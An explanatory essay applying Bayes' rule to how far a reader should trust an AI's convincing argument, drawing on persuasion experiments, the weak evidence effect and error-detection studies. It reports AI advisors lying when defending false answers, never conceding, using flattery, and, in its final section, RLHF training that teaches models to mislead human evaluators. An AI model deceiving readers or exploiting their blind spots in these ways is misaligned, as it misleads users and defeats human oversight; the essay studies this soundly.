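# How much to believe an argument you cannot refute from an AI that can argue either side

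## The problem and the arithmetic it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion and, on request, an equally fluent one for the opposite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told such models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory, and people's belief moved about equally far in both directions. Someone who is convinced by such an argument and cannot find a flaw in it may have heard a sound argument, or may have heard just one of two equally impressive arguments for opposite conclusions. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives how far their belief should move, and it needs only a few estimates.

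In an invented example, a reader thinks it 20% likely that farmed insects can feel pain. An AI argues that they can and cites five pieces of research. The reader checks all of it for mistakes and finds none. The claim about insects is the *conclusion*, and everything the AI says to support it in that conversation (facts, citations, reasoning, wording) is its *case*.

An AI arguing this side could draw on real material. In May 2026, biologists in Australia published an experiment on 80 house crickets, a commonly farmed species. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, they held a soldering iron at 65°C against one antenna for five seconds, and the crickets were then more than twice as likely to groom that antenna as they were when the iron was cold. In November, 126 academics and professionals sent UK ministers an open letter about animal sentience. Veit (2026), one of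 the signatories, writes in *Breaking News* that the evidence for certain groups of insects is mounting.

An AI arguing the other side would also have evidence to cite. The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* traces the case against insect pain to a 1984 review by the entomologist C. H. Eisemann, who concluded that insect nervous systems are too simple, and too unlike ours, for pain like ours. People who agree with him still cite ants that walk on broken legs and mantids that keep mating while another mantid eats them. The review *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) describes definitive proof of insect pain as elusive and data on the farmed species as limited. So a reader could reasonably start at 20% and end up well above it.

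### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% becomes 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. The reader's odds before hearing the case are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives, the rule is a single multiplication:

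posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. The term "likelihood" confuses people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls it unfortunate. It means the probability of the observation given the claim, not the probability of the claim given the observation, which is what Bayes' rule calculates.

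*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example with the same starting odds as the insect reader's. A patient's odds of being sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so a positive result changes the odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%. If the test also came back positive for 90% of healthy people, the ratio would be 1 and the doctor would learn nothing from a positive result, even though the test would still detect 90% of sick people.

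Arguments fit the same scheme. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) measures an argument's strength by its likelihood ratio and calls the denominator the false positive rate, as in medicine. In the insect example, the observation is "an AI gave me a case for this conclusion and I found no flaw in it". Suppose, using made-up figures, the reader guesses that this would happen 80% of the time if farmed insects feel pain and 10% of the time if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, and belief rises from 20% to 67%.

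Counting claims gives the same answer. Of 100 claims that each have a 20% chance of being true, 20 are true and 80 are false. Flawless-looking cases turn up for 16 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones, so 16 of the 24 claims with such a case are true, or 67%.

### What is wrong with the 10%

Nearly all of that rise comes from the second guess. The reader could raise the 80% to its maximum of 100% and belief would only go from 67% to 71%. The false positive rate has far more room to do damage, as the same made-up example shows when only that rate changes:

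| Chance of such a case if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing the case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% |

A guess as low as 10% probably comes from experience with people, who tend to argue badly for things that are false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. Participants answered them alone, then discussed some of them, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. The fourth experiment used questions on which people felt sure of their answers, and the advisors were either other participants or OpenAI's GPT-5. In the last conversation, where the advisor always disagreed with the participant,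 human advisors won people over 65% of the time when defending the true answer and 33% of the time when defending the false one. When they had to defend a false answer that they had themselves rejected, the rate was 26%.

This handicap was much smaller for the AI, which won 78% of the time when it argued for true answers and 63% when it argued for false ones. Across all four experiments, in the conversations that allow a fair comparison, the figures for AI advisors were 81% and 71%.

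Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough likelihood ratio for "this advisor persuaded me". Jones and colleagues do not make this calculation. The ratio is about 2 for the human advisors, which would raise the insect reader's belief from 20% to 33%. For the AI advisors, the pooled figures give a ratio of 1.14, which would raise it to 22%.

The 22% is only an indication. Participants could not look anything up, and in the first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. They were also deciding whether to switch answers, which is a looser test than looking for a flaw, and a reader who spends an hour looking for one may well do better. Knowing something beforehand also helps. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but about 1 point among people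 who were 50% confident. On that confidence scale, 0% means having no idea, so a reader who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and is therefore 80% sure it is false, would be at about 60%. That is uncomfortably close to the 50% level, where true and false cases persuade almost equally well.

### Alexander's argument for ignoring convincing arguments

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, develops this thought in an essay about clever people, first posted in January 2013, before chatbots of this kind existed. A friend had complained to him that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, and won't accept a conclusion even when shown a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that it would be terrible for most people to have this skill. He writes that he could out-argue the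 average uneducated person on most topics and leave them unable to say why he was wrong, and that experts who have spent their lives honing their arguments could do the same to him.

He had already been through this as a young reader of pseudohistory. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, an unorthodox account of ancient history, seemed to him so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he read them, they were devastating, and he could not believe he had ever fallen for Velikovsky. Then the replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted, and he switched sides several more times as he read further.

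Reading further into the dispute didn't help Alexander decide what to believe, but reading other cranks did. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, all had what looked like insurmountable evidence, and their theories contradicted one another. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or megatsunamis from a meteor strike. At most one of those four explanations can be right, so at least three false theories had looked practically proven to him. Alexander concluded that he was simply gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

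Alexander's general rule is that if he knows a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should stick with his prior. This is the last row of the table, where the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who starts at 20% stays at 20%. Alexander says that in practice he would go further and refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right. The arithmetic does not support this, because a ratio of 1 gives no reason to lower a 20% belief to zero.

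Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and reserves his refusal to update for famously deceptive kinds of argument in fields he knows little about. His example of the attitude working well is responsible doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until many more have come in, because so many studies turn out to be wrong. He also grants that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something everybody accepts is false.

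How much of this applies to an AI depends on whether its false arguments are just as convincing as its true ones. Alexander had good evidence that this was the case for him when he read about ancient history. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that it is nearly the case in short conversations with an AI, especially when the listener knows little. An AI also removes the safeguard that helped Alexander, who came across rival theories because each had its own author trying to sell a book. A reader who asks one AI to argue one side will not see the other side unless they think to ask for it.

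### What a case contains

Alexander's rule covers how convincing an argument sounds, but an AI's case also includes reported facts that the reader did not know and could look up, such as the crickets grooming the burned antenna. If the report is accurate, such a fact has its own likelihood ratio, which depends on crickets and is the same whoever reports it. The ratio here is probably modest because, according to the review of slaughter methods, few studies combine behavior with measurements of the nervous system, which makes it hard to tell a reflex from an experience. Still, if the report is true, the reader has learned something about insects, even if the AI could have argued the opposite.

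The proviso about accuracy matters a great deal. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisors made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in 7% of those in which they defended a true one. The researchers had explicitly allowed them to lie, so the first figure is weak evidence about ordinary chats. Still, the true and false cases persuaded people almost equally well despite differing enormously in accuracy, which a person could have checked.

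Reasoning is the part of a case that the reader could in principle have done alone. An AI might point out that people take a dog's licking of a hurt paw as a sign of pain, that a cricket's grooming is the same sort of behavior, and that treating the two differently needs a justification. This gives the reader no new facts about insects. Under standard Bayesian theory it should not change the reader's beliefs at all, because the theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power who has already drawn every inference from what they know. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) discusses this assumption, usually called the problem of logical omniscience. Real people do learn from reasoning. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues prove in *Fact-Free Learning* that even a narrow version of the task is computationally hard: finding a small set of variables that accounts for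 a given share of the variation in data one already has. Someone who points out a pattern saves the listener a long search, because checking a pattern is much easier than finding it. The reasoning in a case is therefore useful to the extent that the reader can check it.

Presentation is everything else, such as the fluency, the confident tone, the order of the points and the compliments. If an AI writes equally well for either side, good writing is equally probable whether or not insects feel pain, so its likelihood ratio is 1. People still respond to presentation. Among the persuasion tactics that Jones and colleagues tracked in AI advisors, flattery correlated most strongly with success, but they did not vary it at random, so they cannot say that it caused the success.

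Most experiments measure the three parts mixed together. In one such experiment, the AI always defended a wrong answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. A message that only stated the wrong answer persuaded participants 17% of the time, and a conversation about it persuaded them 42% of the time. The extra 25 points came from some mix of invented facts, bad reasoning and good manners. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with written answers. Adding an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67% to 78% when the AI was right, and lowered it to 17% when the AI was wrong.

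A reader who has just found a case convincing has felt the effect of all three parts at once. To turn that feeling into a number, the reader has to work out how much each part should count when it comes from an AI that could have argued the other side, and what would make it count for more.

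## Estimating what a persuasive case is worth on its own

Two probabilities decide how far a case should move the reader. Let q1 be the chance that the persuader produces a case this compelling if the conclusion is true, and q0 the chance that it does so if the conclusion is false. A *persuader* is any source whose aim is to make the reader accept a given conclusion, such as an AI with instructions to argue for insect pain. The likelihood ratio is q1 divided by q0, so Bayes' rule becomes:

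posterior odds = (q1 / q0) × prior odds

Suppose the AI is so persuasive that it would convince the reader 95% of the time if farmed insects feel pain and 90% of the time if they don't (these figures are invented). The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1.06:4, so the reader's belief that farmed insects feel pain rises from 20% to 20.9%.

A compelling case from this AI barely changes how likely a claim is to be true. If 200 of 1,000 claims are true, the AI makes a compelling case for 190 of them and for 720 of the 800 false ones. So 190 of the 910 claims with a compelling case are true, which is 20.9%, compared with 20% of all the claims.

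q0 is the probability of a compelling case *for* insect pain if insects feel none. It is easily confused with the probability that the same AI could make a compelling case *against* insect pain. An AI that can argue one side compellingly can probably do the same for the other, so the second probability helps in estimating q0, but only q0 goes into the formula.

### When a case is worth nothing

A persuasive case has zero weight exactly when q1 equals q0, meaning the AI is equally likely to convince the reader whether the conclusion is true or false. The AI in the example is skilled enough to convince people of nine false claims in ten, but its success still counts very slightly in the conclusion's favor. A case from an inept persuader can have zero weight. If the persuader convinces the reader 5% of the time whether or not the conclusion is true, the ratio is 1, and its rare successes are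 no evidence for the conclusion.

Great skill limits the weight a persuasive case can carry. Since q1 cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q0. If q0 is 0.90, the ratio is at most 1.11, and the insect reader can end up no higher than 21.7%, however reliably the AI argues for true conclusions. A reader who is confident that q0 is high therefore doesn't need a careful estimate of q1.

The ratio can also be below 1, if the false answer is easier to argue for than the true one. This could happen when the falsehood is intuitive and the truth takes some mathematics to explain. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI won slightly more often with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%) on the questions participants felt least sure about. A gap that size could easily be due to chance.

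### The best of many drafts

The persuader may have tried many cases before showing the reader one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a single draft from a more ordinary persuader convinces the reader with probability 0.30 if the conclusion is true and 0.05 if it is false. This ratio of 6 would raise the insect reader's probability for the conclusion from 20% to 60%.

Now suppose that someone who wants to spread the conclusion has an AI write 50 drafts, tests them on people like the reader, and posts one that works. The chance that at least one draft works is 1 minus the chance that all 50 fail. This is 1 − 0.70⁵⁰, or practically 1, if the conclusion is true, and 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.92, if it is false. The ratio of these two chances is 1.08, compared with 6 for a single draft.

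| Drafts tried | Chance that one convinces, if true | Chance that one convinces, if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 21% |

The posted draft could be word for word the same as a first attempt that would have deserved a ratio of 6. Reading it would not reveal the difference, which lies in the 49 drafts the reader never saw.

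Scientists have the same problem when many teams study one question and only the successes attract attention. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out the chance that a finding is true when at least one of n independent studies reports it. R stands for the prior odds, α for the chance that a study finds an effect that isn't there, and β for the chance that it misses one that is:

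probability that the finding is true = R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

With R = 1/4, β = 0.70 and α = 0.05, this gives the last column of the table.

The formula assumes that each draft is an independent attempt. Fifty drafts by one AI share most of their facts and arguments, so they amount to fewer than fifty attempts. There may also be some false conclusions that no draft could make convincing to this reader. Suppose that half of all false conclusions are like this, and that for the other half each draft has a 0.10 chance of working. The average for a single draft is still 0.05, but after 50 drafts the persuader has succeeded with only about half of the false conclusions. The ratio then settles at about 2, which puts the insect reader at 33%. Writing more drafts therefore removes only the part of the evidence that depended on effort or luck, and a convincing case still rules out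 any false conclusions that no draft could make convincing.

Readers rarely know how many drafts there were. Suppose the insect reader thinks it equally likely that the case is a first attempt or the best of 50. The right method is to average the probabilities of being convinced under each possibility, then divide. The averages are 0.65 if the conclusion is true and 0.49 if it is false, which gives a ratio of only 1.3 and a belief of 25%. Averaging the two ratios, 6 and 1.08, would give 3.5, which is too high. First attempts seldom convince anyone and the best of 50 nearly always does, so a reader who has been convinced is about 90% likely to be looking at the best of 50.

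*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and reveals its result, then may run more in private and reveal only the results it likes. The paper's example is drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others later. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments the sender could run, the sender can avoid suspicion by running that many, even pointless ones, and revealing every result. An audience that is sufficiently unsure of the maximum has reason to suspect hidden failures, and the sender can lose influence, but only when one more favorable result could have benefited the sender.

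An AI that can write another draft in seconds has no obvious maximum, so it cannot clear itself in this way. The search can also happen without any intent to deceive. A reader who keeps replying "make it stronger" until the case feels convincing is doing the searching for the AI, though they at least know how many attempts it took.

### When a poor case counts against its conclusion

The AI with q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.90 produces an unconvincing case 5% of the time if the conclusion is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of an unconvincing case is 0.05/0.10, or one half, which takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:8 and belief from 20% to 11%. An unconvincing case from this AI should lower the reader's belief by about nine percentage points, ten times as much as a compelling case would raise it.

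Of the 1,000 claims, 910 get a compelling case, and 20.9% of those are true. The other 90 get a poor case, and 11.1% of those are true. The weighted average, 0.91 × 20.9% + 0.09 × 11.1%, is still 20%, because sorting the claims into two groups does not change how many are true. The general rule, called *conservation of expected evidence*, is that the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, each weighted by its probability, must equal the belief they started with. So if a compelling case would raise the reader's belief, a poor one must lower it. If the reader is certain beforehand that the case will be compelling, hearing it should not change their belief.

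In a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that when someone sends us an article in favor of a claim, we expect it either to raise our belief or to have no effect. He recommends asking instead whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than we would have expected. By that test, mediocre arguments from a brilliant friend should push us away from the friend's view.

A commenter under the post found a gap in this advice. A study that is weaker than most studies supporting a claim can still count in the claim's favor if the reader had not expected any supporting study so soon. The reader has to compare it with everything that might have happened, including no study appearing at all. This problem doesn't arise when the reader has asked an AI to argue for something, because the AI was bound to produce some case, so only the quality of that case is informative.

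The same commenter objected that people almost never make the best case they can, and often post on social media for social reasons. This matters because an ordinary persuader's failure is only weak evidence against a conclusion. The ordinary persuader with chances of 0.30 and 0.05 fails 70% of the time when the conclusion is true and 95% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 0.74, which lowers the insect reader's probability only from 20% to 16%. A hasty answer from a chatbot that nobody asked to try hard deserves about as little weight.

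### The stick experiment

A weak argument for a claim can make people believe the claim less, which psychologists call the *weak evidence effect*. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when this should happen and tests it with a simple game.

In the model, the listener considers what the speaker would have chosen to say in each possible state of the world. A parameter, β, sets how strongly the listener expects the speaker to favor one side. If β is zero, the listener expects the speaker to pick among the true facts at random and so takes each fact at face value. If β is very large, the listener expects to hear the most favorable fact there is, and so infers from a weak fact that the speaker had nothing better.

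The game has five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant may show the judge one stick. They cannot lie, because they can only show real sticks, and the judge knows which decision each of them wants.

Suppose the contestant who wants a high average shows a 6-inch stick, and that sticks come in whole inches with all lengths equally likely. A judge who treats this as a random stick should put the chance of an average above 5 at about 54%. A judge who is sure it is the longest stick knows that the other four are 6 inches or shorter, and should put the chance at about 3%. (These figures come from counting the possible sets of sticks. Barnett and colleagues do not report them.) The judges differ only in what they assume about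 how the contestant chose the stick.

The experiment's 723 participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as judges and, after seeing the first stick, marked their opinion on a scale from 0 (definitely shorter than 5 inches on average) to 100 (definitely longer). Two thirds of them, 485 people, had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence, a stick only an inch to the contestant's side of the midpoint, backfired with this group. Their average answer was 34.7, where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favor the contestant. The other 238 had expected contestants to hold back, and their average answer was 50.1.

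An earlier run in 2020, with 708 participants, gave a similar result. Barnett and colleagues report an average of 37.5 among those who had expected the strongest stick. They acknowledge that they did not assign people's expectations at random, so the two groups might have differed in some other way, such as attentiveness. The groups did about equally well on checks for consistent answers, which makes inattention an unlikely explanation.

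Participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick moved in the right direction, but not nearly as far as the 3% that logic would require if they had been certain of the contestant's strategy. Some caution was reasonable, since contestants may have motives for showing a weaker stick. One participant advised contestants to "show some variation to gain trust". An AI might likewise leave out its best argument to seem balanced. If it did, a modest case would be weaker evidence that no stronger arguments exist.

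Weak evidence for a conclusion can also lower people's belief in it when no one is trying to persuade them, and then the drop looks more like a mistake. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes earlier research in which participants who received weak evidence that a public policy would succeed thought success less likely than participants who received no evidence. Yet people who judged that evidence in isolation considered it favorable. So a reader should count a weak case against its conclusion only if the source was trying to give the best case it could. For example, a reader asking whether insects feel pain might be told only that pain would be useful to an insect. The reader's belief that insects feel pain should fall if they had asked for the strongest possible case, but it should hardly change if they had asked for one quick reason.

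### The reply that clever arguers give weak evidence, not none

Alexander's rule of sticking with the prior requires q1 to equal q0 exactly. A common reply is that the two are almost never equal, because false claims are usually harder to argue for. Someone defending a true claim can use real facts that agree with one another and survive checking, while someone defending a false claim has to find coincidences, leave things out or make things up. Even a person who decided on the conclusion before seeing any evidence will sometimes fail to make a decent case for it, and will fail more often if it is false. On this view, a clever arguer's success is still weak evidence for the conclusion.

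*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for this with AI. It measured which side models favored on subjective questions, then had them debate, and they were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. But the questions had no agreed answers, so the result connects persuasiveness to sincerity, and it is evidence about truth only to the extent that the models' beliefs tend to be true.

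Jones and colleagues provide more direct support. One of their questions asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it admitted the truth in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. A concession was therefore very strong evidence that the answer the AI had been defending was false.

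The reply becomes weaker as persuaders improve. All of those concessions came from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. Its successor, GPT-5, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations in the fourth experiment. By then the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and others that produced many concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations about false answers. Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 may simply be better at following instructions. Without concessions, the listener loses one of the clearest signs that a case is false.

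A second formula from Ioannidis shows how the ratio changes as a persuader's skill grows. He wrote it to describe bias in research, which turns a share u of the analyses that should have found nothing into positive findings, whether or not the effect is real. Rhetorical skill can work the same way, by making a share u of otherwise unconvincing cases convincing. If it does this for half of the ordinary persuader's failures, the chances rise from 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.65 and 0.525, and the ratio drops from 6 to 1.24. If it does this for 90% of them, the chances rise to 0.93 and 0.905, and the ratio drops to 1.03. The ratio reaches 1 only if the persuader can make every case convincing. So the reply is correct that the weight is not zero, but the weight can become too small to matter.

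AI has already made one kind of persuasive writing less informative. On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs, applicants send a written proposal with their price. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before large language models were common, workers who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to complete it successfully. Tailoring took effort, and the workers who made the effort tended to be better. Employers valued a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average as much as a $26 discount, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After AI made tailoring nearly effortless, it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

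*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and employers who had hired recently discounted tailoring the most. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews instead. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Careful human writers therefore got less credit for their work, and the same may happen to anyone who posts a well-made argument online.

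Unlike a cover letter, an argument can contain facts that constrain what a persuader can say. Greater skill makes persuasiveness weaker evidence of truth only where a lack of skill was keeping false cases from being persuasive. If false cases fail because no good evidence supports them and the reader would notice invented evidence, a better writer gains little. More capable persuaders can also make true cases more informative by finding good evidence that a less capable one would have missed. In the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the true answer, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

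How much of the reply holds therefore depends on the question. It is almost impossible to make a good case for the wrong answer to the sourdough puzzle, but a capable AI could make an impressive case for either side on insect pain without inventing anything, because both sides have real findings and respectable scientists. For a reader asking about insect pain, the existence of a good case is therefore worth little more than the 20.9% in the first example, unless the reader is unusually good at spotting flaws.

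The reader also cannot make up for this by collecting more cases from the same AI. Thirteen independent observations with a ratio of 1.06 would double the odds and take belief from 20% to 34%. But thirteen conversations with one AI about insect pain are not independent, because an AI that has made one compelling case can almost certainly make another, whether or not insects feel pain. Unless the later conversations bring in new facts, the reader should stay close to 21%.

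## What your failure to find a flaw tells you

The insect reader looked for mistakes in the AI's case and found none. How strongly this supports the case depends on how often the reader finds the mistake when there is one. Their *detection rate*, d, is the share of unsound cases in which they find it.

A case for a false conclusion must have a flaw, whether a false statement, a bad inference or an important omission. Suppose the AI can always write a plausible case. A case for a false conclusion then succeeds whenever the reader misses the flaw, so q0 = 1 − d. Suppose also that the AI's cases for true conclusions are sound, and that the reader wrongly objects to 5% of them, so q1 = 0.95.

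With these invented figures, a reader who catches one unsound case in ten gets a ratio of 1.06, the same as in the earlier example of a very persuasive AI, and moves from 20% to 20.9%. That reader should still think it 79% likely that the case has a flaw they didn't notice. A reader who catches eight in ten gets a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and moves from 20% to 54%.

The detection rate explains where q0 comes from and is not a separate factor, because "the case was compelling" and "I found no flaw in it" describe the same event. A reader who multiplied the odds by 4.75 for each would end up at 85% instead of 54%.

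Cases for true conclusions can also be unsound. If 30% of them are, the reader who catches eight flaws in ten will reject many cases whose conclusions are true, so q1 drops to 0.73, the ratio to 3.6 and the final belief to 48%.

Noah Birnbaum, a University of Chicago student who writes about how people should form beliefs, applies similar reasoning to people with strong priors. If they hear a persuasive argument against their view and can't say what is wrong with it, he thinks they should suspect that the replies to it are better than they appear. He admits that this looks like motivated reasoning from the outside, and often is. The arithmetic supports him if the prior was reasonable. Even with a detection rate of 80%, someone who gave the argument's conclusion a 1% chance should raise that to only about 5%.

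### When finding nothing is evidence

"Nobody has refuted it, so it is probably true" has the same form as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". Textbooks call this the *argument from ignorance* and list it as a fallacy. But Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments of this form are reasonable and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

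Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, explain the difference with a drug that someone calls safe because tests have found no toxic effects. Let h be the prior probability that the drug is toxic, n the chance that the test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, and l the chance that it shows none if the drug is safe. After a test that shows nothing:

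probability that the drug is safe = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

The insect reader can use the same formula, replacing toxicity with a flaw and the test with their own scrutiny. Suppose they start out 80% sure that the argument has a flaw (h = 0.8) and would find none in 95% of flawless arguments (l = 0.95). If they then find no flaw, the probability that there is none is 20.9% for a detection rate (n = d) of 10%, and 54% for a rate of 80%. Hahn and colleagues think the ghost argument is weak because nobody has a sensitive test for ghosts and most people's prior belief in them is low.

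They also give the example of a staff picnic. Someone asks the organizer whether Smith is coming, and the organizer answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this reveals nothing about Smith's plans, but if everybody has replied, Smith must be coming. The more people have replied, the more confident one can be that he is. A search for flaws works the same way. Suppose an unsound case for insect pain has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of its five citations, and that reading the cited study always exposes it. A reader who has read one study has a detection rate of 20% and, having found no flaw, should raise their confidence in the case from 20% to 23%. A reader who has read four without finding a flaw should raise it to 54%.

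To find out whether people reason like this, Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate arguments about whether a book was on a library shelf, a train stopped at a station, a hospital had carried out a procedure, or two countries had a secret treaty. Some of the arguments had the same form as the one about ghosts, such as "the catalogue doesn't say that the book is missing, so it is there". These scored 3.4 out of 10 on average, but the library version scored 6.2, higher than the 4.0 for the more ordinary inference that a book is absent because the catalogue doesn't list it as present. So the students did not reject the form outright, and their ratings varied with the source and what it could be expected to record. The case for reasoning this way still rests on the formula, because the ratings show only what people find convincing.

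The formula can mislead someone who applies it to only one side. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) proves that failing to find a good argument for a claim can be evidence against it. The main conditions are that the person is unsure how many good arguments exist, and that a larger number would make the claim more likely and a failed search less likely. But the person may also have failed to find a good argument against the claim, and Eva and Hartmann warn that ignoring this leaves out relevant evidence. A reader who can't refute the case for insect pain should therefore also ask whether they can refute the case against it.

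### Experts and laypeople

Your failure to find a flaw in an argument tells you more if you know enough about the subject to recognise one. In an experiment in *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), students read a pupil's application to study mathematics at university, along with a reference that said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The reference lowered their opinion of him when it came from his mathematics teacher, but made no reliable difference when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. The missing praise for his mathematics mattered only if the writer would have known whether he deserved it. In the same way, "I see nothing wrong with this" is better evidence for an argument about insect nervous systems when it comes from a specialist than when it comes from someone new to the subject.

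*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports how often ordinary readers detected errors in an experiment. The researchers paid 800 online workers to read one AI-written explanation each, about whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. They had planted an error in some of the explanations. When asked, 15.5% of the workers who read an explanation without a planted error said its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table gives the figures for the three types of planted error. Its last two columns are not from the paper and are based on the assumption that every argument for a false conclusion contains an error of the type shown.

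| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Likelihood ratio of reporting none | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing step | 39% | 1.4 | 26% |
| An invented detail | 66% | 2.5 | 39% |
| A contradiction | 69% | 2.7 | 41% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. They were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six AI models. Someone who spends an hour on a case should do better than these workers, who read quickly.

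Experts also miss many errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal gave 607 of its reviewers three reports of medical trials with nine major errors added, and they found 2.6 on average. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors.

Experts are much safer against careless persuaders than against careful ones. Finding 2.6 of nine errors is a rate of 29%. A reviewer with an independent 29% chance of catching each error would find at least one of the nine 95% of the time, which may be enough to make them distrust the report. But if the report had only one error, and it was fatal, they would miss it 71% of the time. If an AI's unsound cases had just one flaw each, such a reviewer's failure to find a flaw would have a ratio of 1.3 and raise a 20% belief to 25%.

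The detection rate also explains why Alexander could refuse to update on arguments about ancient history and still trust his own reasoning in most other matters. His detection rate for ancient history was near zero. A professor of archaeology who read the same books might have caught most of the flaws, and would have had reason to take seriously any theory in which they found none.

### Persuaders who learn what the reader misses

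A reader's detection rate depends on the persuader as well as the reader. Suppose unsound cases contain ten equally common kinds of flaw, and a reader always catches nine of them but never the tenth. Against a persuader who makes mistakes at random, the reader's detection rate is 90%, and finding no flaw should raise their confidence in the case from 20% to about 70%. But a persuader who has learned that the reader misses the tenth kind will use only that kind. The detection rate then drops to zero, even though the reader is as careful as before.

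AI training can produce such a persuader without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of, so a chatbot can be rewarded for making mistakes that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models this way and had people judge their answers before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each computer program. On the text questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

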